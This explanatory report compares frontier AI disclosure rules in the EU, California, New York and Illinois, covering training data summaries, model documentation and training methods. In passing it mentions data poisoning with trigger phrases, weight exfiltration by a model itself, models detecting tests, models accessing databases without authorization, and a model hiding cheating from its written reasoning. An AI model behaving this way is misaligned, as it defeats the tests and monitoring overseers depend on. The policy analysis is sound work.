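# What AI safety standards should require frontier developers to disclose: training data, methods, red teaming and model theft

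## What is a disclosure standard for frontier AI, and why have one?

A disclosure standard for frontier AI is a law, code or technical standard that sets out what developers of the most capable AI models must report, in what form, when and to whom. The reports may go to the public, a regulator, a customer or an auditor. Airlines, banks and hospitals have had to follow reporting rules for decades. AI developers mostly chose what to publish until governments began writing rules in 2023. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have rules in force, and rules in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

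A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. US state laws define it as a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, because courts need a threshold they can apply. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

### How developers make a model, and what outsiders do not see

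Developers train a frontier model on a very large body of text and computer code, usually by having it predict the next token (a word or part of one), as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues explained in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Developers get this material by crawling the web, licensing it from vendors and paying people to produce it. They know where it came from, whether its owners agreed to its use and what the filters removed, but someone who only uses the finished model can't reliably work this out.

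Training turns the data into model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The training program repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions. Developers then train the model further on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which shapes its behaviour by rewarding some outputs over others. The developer knows what the rewards favoured, how much computing the training took and who inside the company can access the weights, but outsiders generally do not. Access matters because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

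Before releasing a model, the developer tests it through capability evaluations and red teaming. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what the model can do, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to draw out harmful behaviour or get past the safeguards. The developer then knows what the testers tried, how long they had, what worked and what it fixed afterwards. Outsiders get the system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe it and its safety tests, but much of this detail may be missing from it. By then, staff may also have been using the model inside the company for some time without anyone outside knowing it existed.

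A developer can release a model as a chatbot, through an interface that other companies' software calls, or by publishing the weights. New information keeps arising after release, as users find ways around the safeguards, the model does something nobody asked for, or somebody breaks into the developer's systems. Exfiltration is the copying of weights out of those systems without permission, whether by an outsider, an employee or the model itself. A rival can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs.

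A standard could require developers to disclose four kinds of information from this process: training data, training methods, the practice and results of red teaming, and thefts of models and related incidents. A developer can describe the first three in a document at release. A theft can happen at any time, so a rule about thefts needs a reporting deadline and somebody to receive the report.

Little of this reached the public before the current rules applied. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 32% for where training data came from, 47% for the model's risks, 31% for what the developer did about those risks and 15% for effects after release. The index relied on reports that the developers submitted themselves,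 so it measured how much they disclosed, not whether it was true. Bommasani and colleagues also noted that outsiders could not tell whether leading developers protected model weights with basic measures such as insider threat detection.

### Laws, codes, technical standards and promises

A law binds everyone within its scope, and a breach can bring a penalty. One example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Unusually, it requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and then to comply with that framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

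The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, manage their risks, report incidents and keep them secure, but it gives few specifics. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act either way. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that don't sign may get more requests for information.

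A technical standard specifies how to do or document something, and usually comes from a standards body. It has no legal force until a law or contract refers to it. The EU Act lets developers rely on a European harmonised standard, and SB 53 makes large developers describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks.

Developers have also made voluntary commitments. Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments connected with the Seoul summit of May 2024, which included publishing safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping these commitments and other leading developers a C or worse. California's legislature similarly found, in the opening of SB 53, that the major developers had adopted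 frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

### The case for disclosure

Developers know far more about their models than governments do. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, give the example of early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the broad class that includes every frontier model. Aviation regulators can inspect a new aircraft, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Kolt and colleagues argue that without comparable access, officials cannot judge a model's risks for themselves or decide where to intervene. They also expect reporting to change what developers do, since a company that must show its test results to others has a reason to test properly. Support for reporting also comes from within the industry. Google DeepMind staff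 co-wrote the 2024 paper, and the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which called for reporting requirements, had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

The other argument for disclosure concerns timing. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill than SB 53, and asked a group of academics for advice. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues addressed what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose useless rules, but one that waits for good evidence may act too late to prevent harm. They proposed starting with rules that produce evidence. They also rejected the idea that only past harm counts as evidence, pointing out that people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

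Bommasani and colleagues called the approach "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to understand their own technology, requires them to publish what they know about its risks, and arranges for others to check. As historical warnings, they cited tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which held research on the harm their products did while the public and legislators argued without it. They said they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

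Their own report shows how disclosure can inform policy. Between the draft of March 2025 and the final version of June, they concluded that the evidence of weapons risks had grown, relying heavily on system cards. In February 2025, Anthropic had written of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and in May its system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company had added them. No law required either document. This supports the claim that such information is useful, but it also shows that companies were already publishing some of it voluntarily. The case for a law therefore has to rest on the companies and subjects that voluntary publication misses.

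Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) update the argument in *Trust but Verify*, a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November 2026. They write that models have now found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and accessed external databases without authorization, risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed. They regard SB 53 as a first step whose value depends on choices still open, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incoming incident reports. Several of the same people worked on the California report, so *Trust but Verify* develops the original argument but doesn't independently endorse it.

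### The case against

One objection to a disclosure standard is that disclosure takes effort and may reveal little. SB 53 gives this objection some support. With each new model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report giving the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most of that would be on a product page anyway. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These are more useful, but they are only summaries, and the developer may redact them to protect trade secrets or security.

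A published statement can also be false. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Even an honest disclosure can mislead. Bommasani and colleagues described methods for evaluating models as nascent and ad hoc, and noted new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested. A good test result may therefore reassure readers more than it should.

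Disclosure has drawbacks beyond the staff time it takes. Details of a safeguard may help somebody defeat it, details of training may help a competitor, and a company that operates in several jurisdictions may have to report the same thing several times in different forms. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge most of these drawbacks, and they treat transparency as a means to accountability that is often insufficient without verification.

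The objection has to be tested item by item, because the harm and value of disclosure vary so much. Publishing a release date does no harm but gives a regulator almost no useful information. A prompt report of stolen weights could badly embarrass the company and still be the only thing that lets a government respond in time. The test for each item is whether the recipient could act on the information, whether anyone would notice if it were false, and what damage its release could do.

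### From one executive order to four sets of rules

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first US reporting duty of this kind. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training activities, who owned and possessed the model weights, and the results of red teaming. The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. The reports went to the government, not the public. Kolt and colleagues pointed out that the order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS traces the 10^26 threshold in most of the state bills back to it.

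The EU enacted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, which brought it close to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which goes further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in all three states.

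| Rules | Whom they cover | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Basic duties for general-purpose models from 10^23 operations; the fullest duties from 10^25 | August 2025; enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | 1 January 2027 |
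| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The thresholds are less rigid in Europe, where the AI Office can exempt a model above 10^25 operations or designate a smaller one as posing systemic risk. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, but left them to future legislation.

The rules also differ in the risks they cover. The state laws cover catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The EU Code also covers harmful manipulation, and its reportable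 harms include damage to fundamental rights and the environment.

The tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26 may matter a good deal in practice. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two thresholds. By that count, the state thresholds would cover only xAI and OpenAI. But in January 2026 Kodama and Chen also named Google and Anthropic among the developers that California and EU law govern. Epoch's figures are outside estimates, and the public cannot check them against the mandatory disclosures, because the transparency report that SB 53 requires need not include the amount of computing. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and under the law it should aim for ones that someone other than the developer can verify.

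## What should developers disclose about training data?

Developers that have put a new general-purpose model on the EU market since August 2025 must already publish a summary of the model's training data, using a European Commission template. California has required a looser summary since January 2026. Both rules exist mainly for copyright holders and people concerned about their personal data, so it isn't obvious that they do much for safety.

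### Who needs which facts

A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on a pirated copy of their book needs to know whether the book was in the data and where the developer got it. Someone with a privacy complaint needs to know the same about their own posts or emails, and whether anyone asked for consent. A general description of the data isn't enough to answer either of them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures into levels. At the first level, the developer describes the data's sources, size, licences, vendors and processing. At the second, it gives some access to the data itself, ranging from a yes-or-no answer about whether the training data contains a submitted document to a copy of the whole dataset. Shen and colleagues conclude that, for personal information, current laws require only descriptions, which aren't enough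 for people who want to check what happened to their own data. Questioning the model doesn't help much either, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it.

A researcher studying bias needs to know the proportions of the training text, such as how much is in each language, and how the developer chose that text. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, and that outsiders don't know what determines which pages these crawlers fetch first. Earlier research suggests that the way crawlers prioritise pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions.

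A safety test can give a misleading score if its questions leaked into the training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. This can make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of weapons knowledge, or safer than it is on a test of good behaviour. Anyone relying on a score needs to know how much that particular test overlaps with the training data.

Tampering with training data is harder to spot. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect them, so that the trained model misbehaves when a prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents could make models produce gibberish in response to the trigger, and that this number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.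 Anyone investigating such an attack needs to know where each batch of data came from, who could have altered it and how the developer screened it.

The remaining safety concern is dangerous knowledge, such as detailed virology or laboratory methods for handling pathogens. Executive Order 14110 treated one kind of data as a risk in itself by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained on genetic sequences. A general-purpose model learns from a large part of the web, so it is useful to know what the developer removed from its training data.

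### Datasheets for datasets

The idea of a standard document about training data comes largely from *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a datasheet listing its operating limits and test results. They proposed that a dataset's creators write prose answers to a list of questions about it.

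The questions follow the stages of a dataset's life. Its makers explain why they created it and who funded it. They describe what it contains, whether anyone can be identified from it, how they collected it, and whether the people whose data they collected knew and agreed. They record how they cleaned and labelled it and whether they kept the raw version. They also state which uses are suitable and which to avoid, how they will distribute the dataset, and who will maintain it and correct errors.

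Gebru and colleagues were writing partly for people deciding whether to train on a particular dataset. A frontier developer mixes many datasets, much of the material comes straight from the web, and readers of the disclosure can't choose a different mix. The current public forms keep many of the questions about contents and collection but drop most of those about reasons. Orr objects to this omission, arguing that developers build datasets through ad hoc decisions, and that nobody can contest those decisions when a list of contents doesn't explain them. This is a strong argument about bias, but it matters less to the novelist, who could make good use of a reliable list of contents without knowing the reasons.

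### The EU template, part by part

The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form of about six pages for this summary. The form applies to every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including those that release models as open source. It covers every stage of training, but not material that a model only looks up while answering a question. The Commission wants the summaries to help people enforce copyright and data protection rights, and to help other companies judge how diverse the data is. It also mentions research and fair competition. Its stated aims don't include addressing catastrophic risk, though it hopes researchers will be able to assess harms associated with the data.

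The first part of the EU AI Act's training-data summary identifies the developer, the model and any earlier model it modifies. The developer then ticks a size band for each type of data, describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the date it last collected data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The top band already starts too low to separate models. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* notes that SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, falls in the same text band as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5.

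The second part deals with sources, and the amount of detail varies a lot between them.

| Source | What the developer must publish | What it can leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller ones |
| Private datasets licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of data | Who the licensors are and what they supplied |
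| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that aren't publicly known |
| Data scraped from the web | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour; dates; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains | The other 90% of domains; individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it trained on data from the model's users or from its other products, and which products | How much it used |
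| Synthetic data (made by AI models) | Names of the models that made it, if on the market; information about any others | How much it used |
| Anything else | A description in prose | Amounts |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. The Commission lets developers give so little detail on licensed data because the rights holders already know about the contracts they signed. That reasoning works for copyright, but it leaves out researchers, who didn't sign the contracts and may want to know whether the data includes, say, a commercial archive of biology papers.

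For scraped data, the developer ranks domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that companies couldn't tell how to measure size, or whether to calculate the 10% separately for each type of data, such as text or images, or for all of it together. If a developer measured everything together in bytes, sites with a few long videos would push text sites off the list.

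In the third part, on processing, the developer explains how it respects signals from site owners who opt their content out of text and data mining, and describes in general terms how it removes illegal content. The Commission excludes "data selection practices" from this part, such as selecting data to increase a model's capability.

The developer must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market. If further training on new data changes the summary, the developer must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models already on the market before August 2025, the deadline is August 2027. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the data.

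### An example: 200,000 domains out of 2 million

Suppose a large developer scraped 2 million domains and used content from all of them. Under the 10% rule, it would list the 200,000 that supplied the most content and leave out the other 1.8 million. A small company that scraped the same domains would list only 1,000.

A newspaper that finds its domain on the list learns that the developer scraped its site and trained on some of what it took, but not which articles or how many. With the crawler's name and the collection dates as well, the newspaper's lawyers have a place to start, and its engineers can search their server logs for the crawler and block it in future.

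A poet with a small website probably won't find it on the list, but its absence doesn't show whether the developer used the poems. The site may be among the 1.8 million unlisted domains. The developer may also have obtained the poems from somebody else's site, or from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that is reported under public datasets and doesn't count towards the domain list. The Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders who ask about unlisted domains, but answering is voluntary. Creative groups had wanted much more than this and criticised the final template, as did the European Federation of Journalists in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025).

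A safety researcher might notice that the same list includes a server for biology papers and a code-sharing site where people post test questions. The researcher would then know that the developer took something from both, but not whether filters removed the papers on dangerous viruses or the test questions. Poisoning would be almost impossible to detect from the list. If the unlisted sites supplied an average of only 20 pages each, they would account for 36 million pages, and Souly and colleagues needed about 250 to poison a model.

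Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that large developers all rely on essentially the same public web data for the first stage of training. If so, publishing a list of that data would do little harm to their competitive position, but it would also do little to explain why one model is more dangerous than another.

### The Model Documentation Form and California's law

The summary is the public part of what EU law requires. Developers must also keep technical documentation, for which the Code of Practice provides a Model Documentation Form. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, and companies that build products on the model receive some of it.

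On the form, the developer states the type and origin of its training, testing and validation data, the number of data points (in tokens, images or another stated unit), and the subjects, regions and languages included. The developer also describes how it obtained, selected, cleaned and processed the data, including how people labelled it and which models generated any synthetic data. It then describes its measures for detecting unsuitable sources and bias.

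The form goes well beyond the public template, particularly on selection. Companies that build on the model get the type of data, its origin and how the developer processed it, while the entries on selection, unsuitable sources and bias go only to the authorities. The form's examples of unsuitable material include child abuse images and personal data that would be unlawful to process. A developer could also describe there how it filters hazardous but lawful science, though the form doesn't specifically require it.

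California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, applies to generative AI of any size and isn't a frontier law. It covers systems released to Californians since January 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the 12 topics that a developer must address in a "high-level summary" on its website:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
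- the number of data points, in ranges if necessary, and their types
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

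The California summary has no domain list and no standard form, so each company decides what "high-level" means. The statute sets no penalty of its own and would probably be enforced through the state's general unfair competition law. AB 2013 remains in force while xAI challenges it on trade-secret and free-speech grounds. OpenAI's summary under the law groups data across its systems, so readers can't tell what went into any particular model. Orr adds that OpenAI doesn't tell copyright holders whether their work is in the data.

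### What developers have published in Europe

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026, five months after the EU duty began, and found four (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a file that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, because it closely resembled the template, although Microsoft hadn't labelled it as the required summary.

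They broke the template into 242 checks. The field for the developer's name and contact details, for example, became two. For each check, an assessor gave 1 point if the information was sufficient, half a point if it was partly sufficient and 0 if not, then weighted the result by the importance of the question. The team averaged these results into a transparency score, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, for whether people can find and understand it. They treated optional fields as compulsory, so developers gained by volunteering more information. A second assessor reviewed the work with the first, and they recorded no disagreements.

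| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The scores show that developers can fill in the template well, but not that their answers are true, because the assessors had the documents but not the training data. Developers with little to declare can also get generous scores. Bria got an A for usefulness, but it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Three of the four proper summaries came from small organisations that emphasise open data, so they are weak evidence of how a company facing copyright lawsuits will behave.

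Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and many more summaries appeared. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps a running list. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count as of 7 August. In a later count, published in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the team had found 80 summaries and judged that 46 models still lacked one.

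The leading developers now publish summaries for at least some models, but the lab graded them poorly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got C and D+, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C, and xAI's Grok 4.5 got C for both. Models from Pleias got the best grades, A+ for both. These are one team's judgements against its own criteria, but the largest gap is easy to confirm. In August, the lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires a list.

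In the field for domain names, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes kinds of site, such as academic repositories and government resources, but lists no domains. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a similar description in that field and adds that the data includes sites ending in ".com, .org, and .net". Both companies name Common Crawl as a source but don't say which editions they used. The lab points out that Common Crawl publishes a new edition periodically, so naming the edition would let people look up which pages it contained.

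Other answers are just as hard to use. OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no when asked whether it had commercial licences with rights holders, and wrote in a third option, "Other". On private datasets, it wrote that it had obtained "data spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) uses the same phrase in an almost identical sentence. On user data, OpenAI answered no for interactions with the model and yes for other products, naming ChatGPT. Anthropic answered yes to both. The companies may have read the question differently, so nobody can safely compare their answers.

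It isn't always clear which models need a summary. In 2025, Open Future warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that developers might present new models as updates to old ones to postpone the duty to publish a summary. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledged that OpenAI might not have to publish one if Sol derives from Luna. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra applies in advance to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

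According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission used its new powers for the first time to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright compliance. It didn't name the companies. Until it decides whether describing the kinds of site satisfies the domain rule, other developers have little reason to publish more.

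### Does any of this bear on safety?

Readers learn little about a model's dangers from a list of its training sources, which is an argument for leaving training data out of safety standards. That argument is mostly right about the present public forms. The template's question about filtering concerns illegal content, and a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is legal. In response to that question, OpenAI lists techniques that its screening "may include", and Anthropic mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Neither answer shows whether the company removed anything about pathogens or cyberattacks. The template also has no field for overlap between training data and tests, or for signs of tampering.

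The synthetic-data field is an exception. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 generated some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. If somebody later discovers a hidden flaw in GPT-5.5, people will know to look for it in Astra. Anthropic disclosed only the kinds of model it used and that some were its own unreleased models. That is less useful for tracing a flaw, but outsiders still learn that unreleased models helped to train a released one.

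The objection fails as a claim about training data in general. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) describes models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, but filtering is a real safeguard, especially for models with published weights, which users can retrain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also treats data-level measures as a distinct category of risk mitigation.

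A safety standard should therefore require a developer to report in detail what it did to the data. The developer should state which subjects it filtered, what share of documents it removed and how many hazardous documents people found when they checked a sample of the remaining data by hand. It should also report whether the filter covered licensed, user and synthetic data as well as web pages, because material filtered from one source can still enter through another.

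For each evaluation in the system card, developers should disclose how they searched the training data for test questions, what share of the questions they found, and how the score changed without them. They should include the search method because a search for identical wording will miss translations and paraphrases. The EU template helps a little by requiring the latest date of data collection, since a test first published after that date can't have leaked. But for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that "some data" dates from no later than 6 August 2026, which leaves open when it collected the rest.

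To show how it guards against tampering, a developer could report whether it records where each batch of data came from and who could change it, whether it takes digital fingerprints of files to detect later changes, and how it screens for planted documents. It should also say whether its data vendors do the same. These measures might still miss 250 bad documents, but after an attack they would help investigators find the source and identify other models trained on it.

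Some of these facts are also easier to check than a list of sources. Shen and colleagues note that nobody can readily confirm such a list is complete without already knowing what to look for. But an outsider who doubts a claim about filtering can test the model on the subjects the developer says it removed. Good answers wouldn't prove the claim false, because the model might have inferred some of them from ordinary science, but they would give a regulator a reason to ask for the filter's records.

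## What should developers disclose about training methods and internal use?

A model's abilities and behaviour depend on how its developer trained it as well as on its data, so two developers could start with the same filtered data and end up with very different models. A standard could require developers to disclose the computing used, the architecture, the stages of training, the principles behind the training, the changes since the last model and the work AI did.

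The amount of computing used to train a model determines which laws apply to it. It is only a rough guide to what the model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

Outsiders usually learn less from a model's architecture, the design of its network. Nearly every frontier model is some kind of transformer, so a developer that writes "transformer" reveals almost nothing. It would be more useful to know whether the model reasons in text that people can read, since some monitoring depends on reading that text.

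An account of the training stages would show what the developer rewarded or penalised. Suppose a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. The model might have learned to stop cheating, or only to stop writing about it. Anyone who later relies on that reasoning to detect cheating needs to know about the penalty.

Some developers also write down the principles they train a model to follow, as Anthropic does in what it calls a constitution. Someone who sees the model behave oddly can then check whether the developer intended that behavior.

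A list of changes since the previous model would help testers decide which old results still apply. Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models* (2025) says that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) analyzed seven models and found "documentation drift", in which companies tended to disclose less about each update as they released models in smaller steps.

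Models now write training code, generate examples and grade results. A flaw in one of those models could pass into the new one at a step no person looked at, so it matters how much of the work AI does.

### The EU form, apart from its data entries

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* covers several of these facts. It marks whether each entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model.

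| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names, release dates, and any released models that this one modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main design choices for the model, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Training stages and methods, and what the developer optimised for | Yes | Yes | No |
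| Reasons for the main training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days | Range | No |
| Computing used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training; computing needed to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended or restricted uses, and suitable kinds of product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware, software and technical means of integration | No | No | Yes |

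Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers must have documentation ready when a model reaches the market, keep it up to date, and retain old versions until ten years after that date. Companies that build on the model should receive the parts meant for them without asking. The authorities receive theirs only if the AI Office makes a request, which must give a legal basis and a purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The AI Office could use the old versions to reconstruct how a model changed, but it might never see the documentation if it has no reason to ask.

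The exact figures are useful because the AI Office can check them against each other. A common rule of thumb is that the first stage of training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the developer reported 2.0 × 10^25, the AI Office would have reason to ask why. A national authority would see only that the model had between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters and used on the order of 10^25 operations, which is consistent with both the estimated and the reported totals.

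However, the check is weaker for the many current models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those parameters count in the calculation, but developers enter the total on the form, so the AI Office would need to ask for the number used per token.

The written entries may reveal much less. The Commission recommends 400 words on the training process, and its sample answer describes a model trained to predict the next word and then trained further on human preferences, which would be true of most recent chatbots. A developer could follow the sample closely and still leave out the penalty for mentioning cheating.

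The entry for earlier models also has a gap, because it doesn't cover models used only inside the company. Developers must name any model they modified or fine-tuned to make the new one, but only if that model was already on the market.

Companies that build on the model don't see how the developer trained it. A company making software for insurers may not need those training details, but it does need to know if an update makes the model refuse ordinary questions about injuries. It can ask the developer for further information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days.

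Not every leading developer has promised to follow these measures. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency duties.

### What the state reports leave out

The basic fields in the US state reports, such as release date, languages and intended uses, contain almost nothing about training methods. Illinois largely followed California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and its reports will have the same basic fields as California's.

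A developer could complete all of these fields by writing that it released a model on 3 March, that the model produces text and images in 40 languages, and that customers may use it for office work but not for weapons. Customers might find these answers useful, but a regulator would learn nothing from them about the computing used, the stages of training or what the developer rewarded. Large developers also add risk summaries, but these cover the finished model's dangers, not how the developer made it.

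A new report is due only for a new or substantially modified model. A series of small updates might never require one, so the latest report can gradually become an inaccurate description of the current model.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by directing the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure standards. These would cover how a model is trained, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. The law firm Alston & Bird says developers would also have to publish a model's version history, which would help with drift. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

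### Disclosure before and during training

State laws require reports by the day of release. The transparency framework Anthropic proposed in 2025 also called for the system card at deployment. By then the developer has finished training the model and may have used it internally for months, so it is too late for a government to prepare.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, starts from the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to assess risks at those stages and to share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Before a large training run, Belfield suggests, a company could share:

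- when it expects training to start and end
- how much computing it expects to use
- what the training data includes, such as biological sequences, and how it guards against poisoning
- how capable it expects the model to be, and whether the model may approach a risk threshold
- how it will watch for new abilities and risks during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how powerful it is and what supplies its energy
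- how it protects the site, the staff and the computer systems
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

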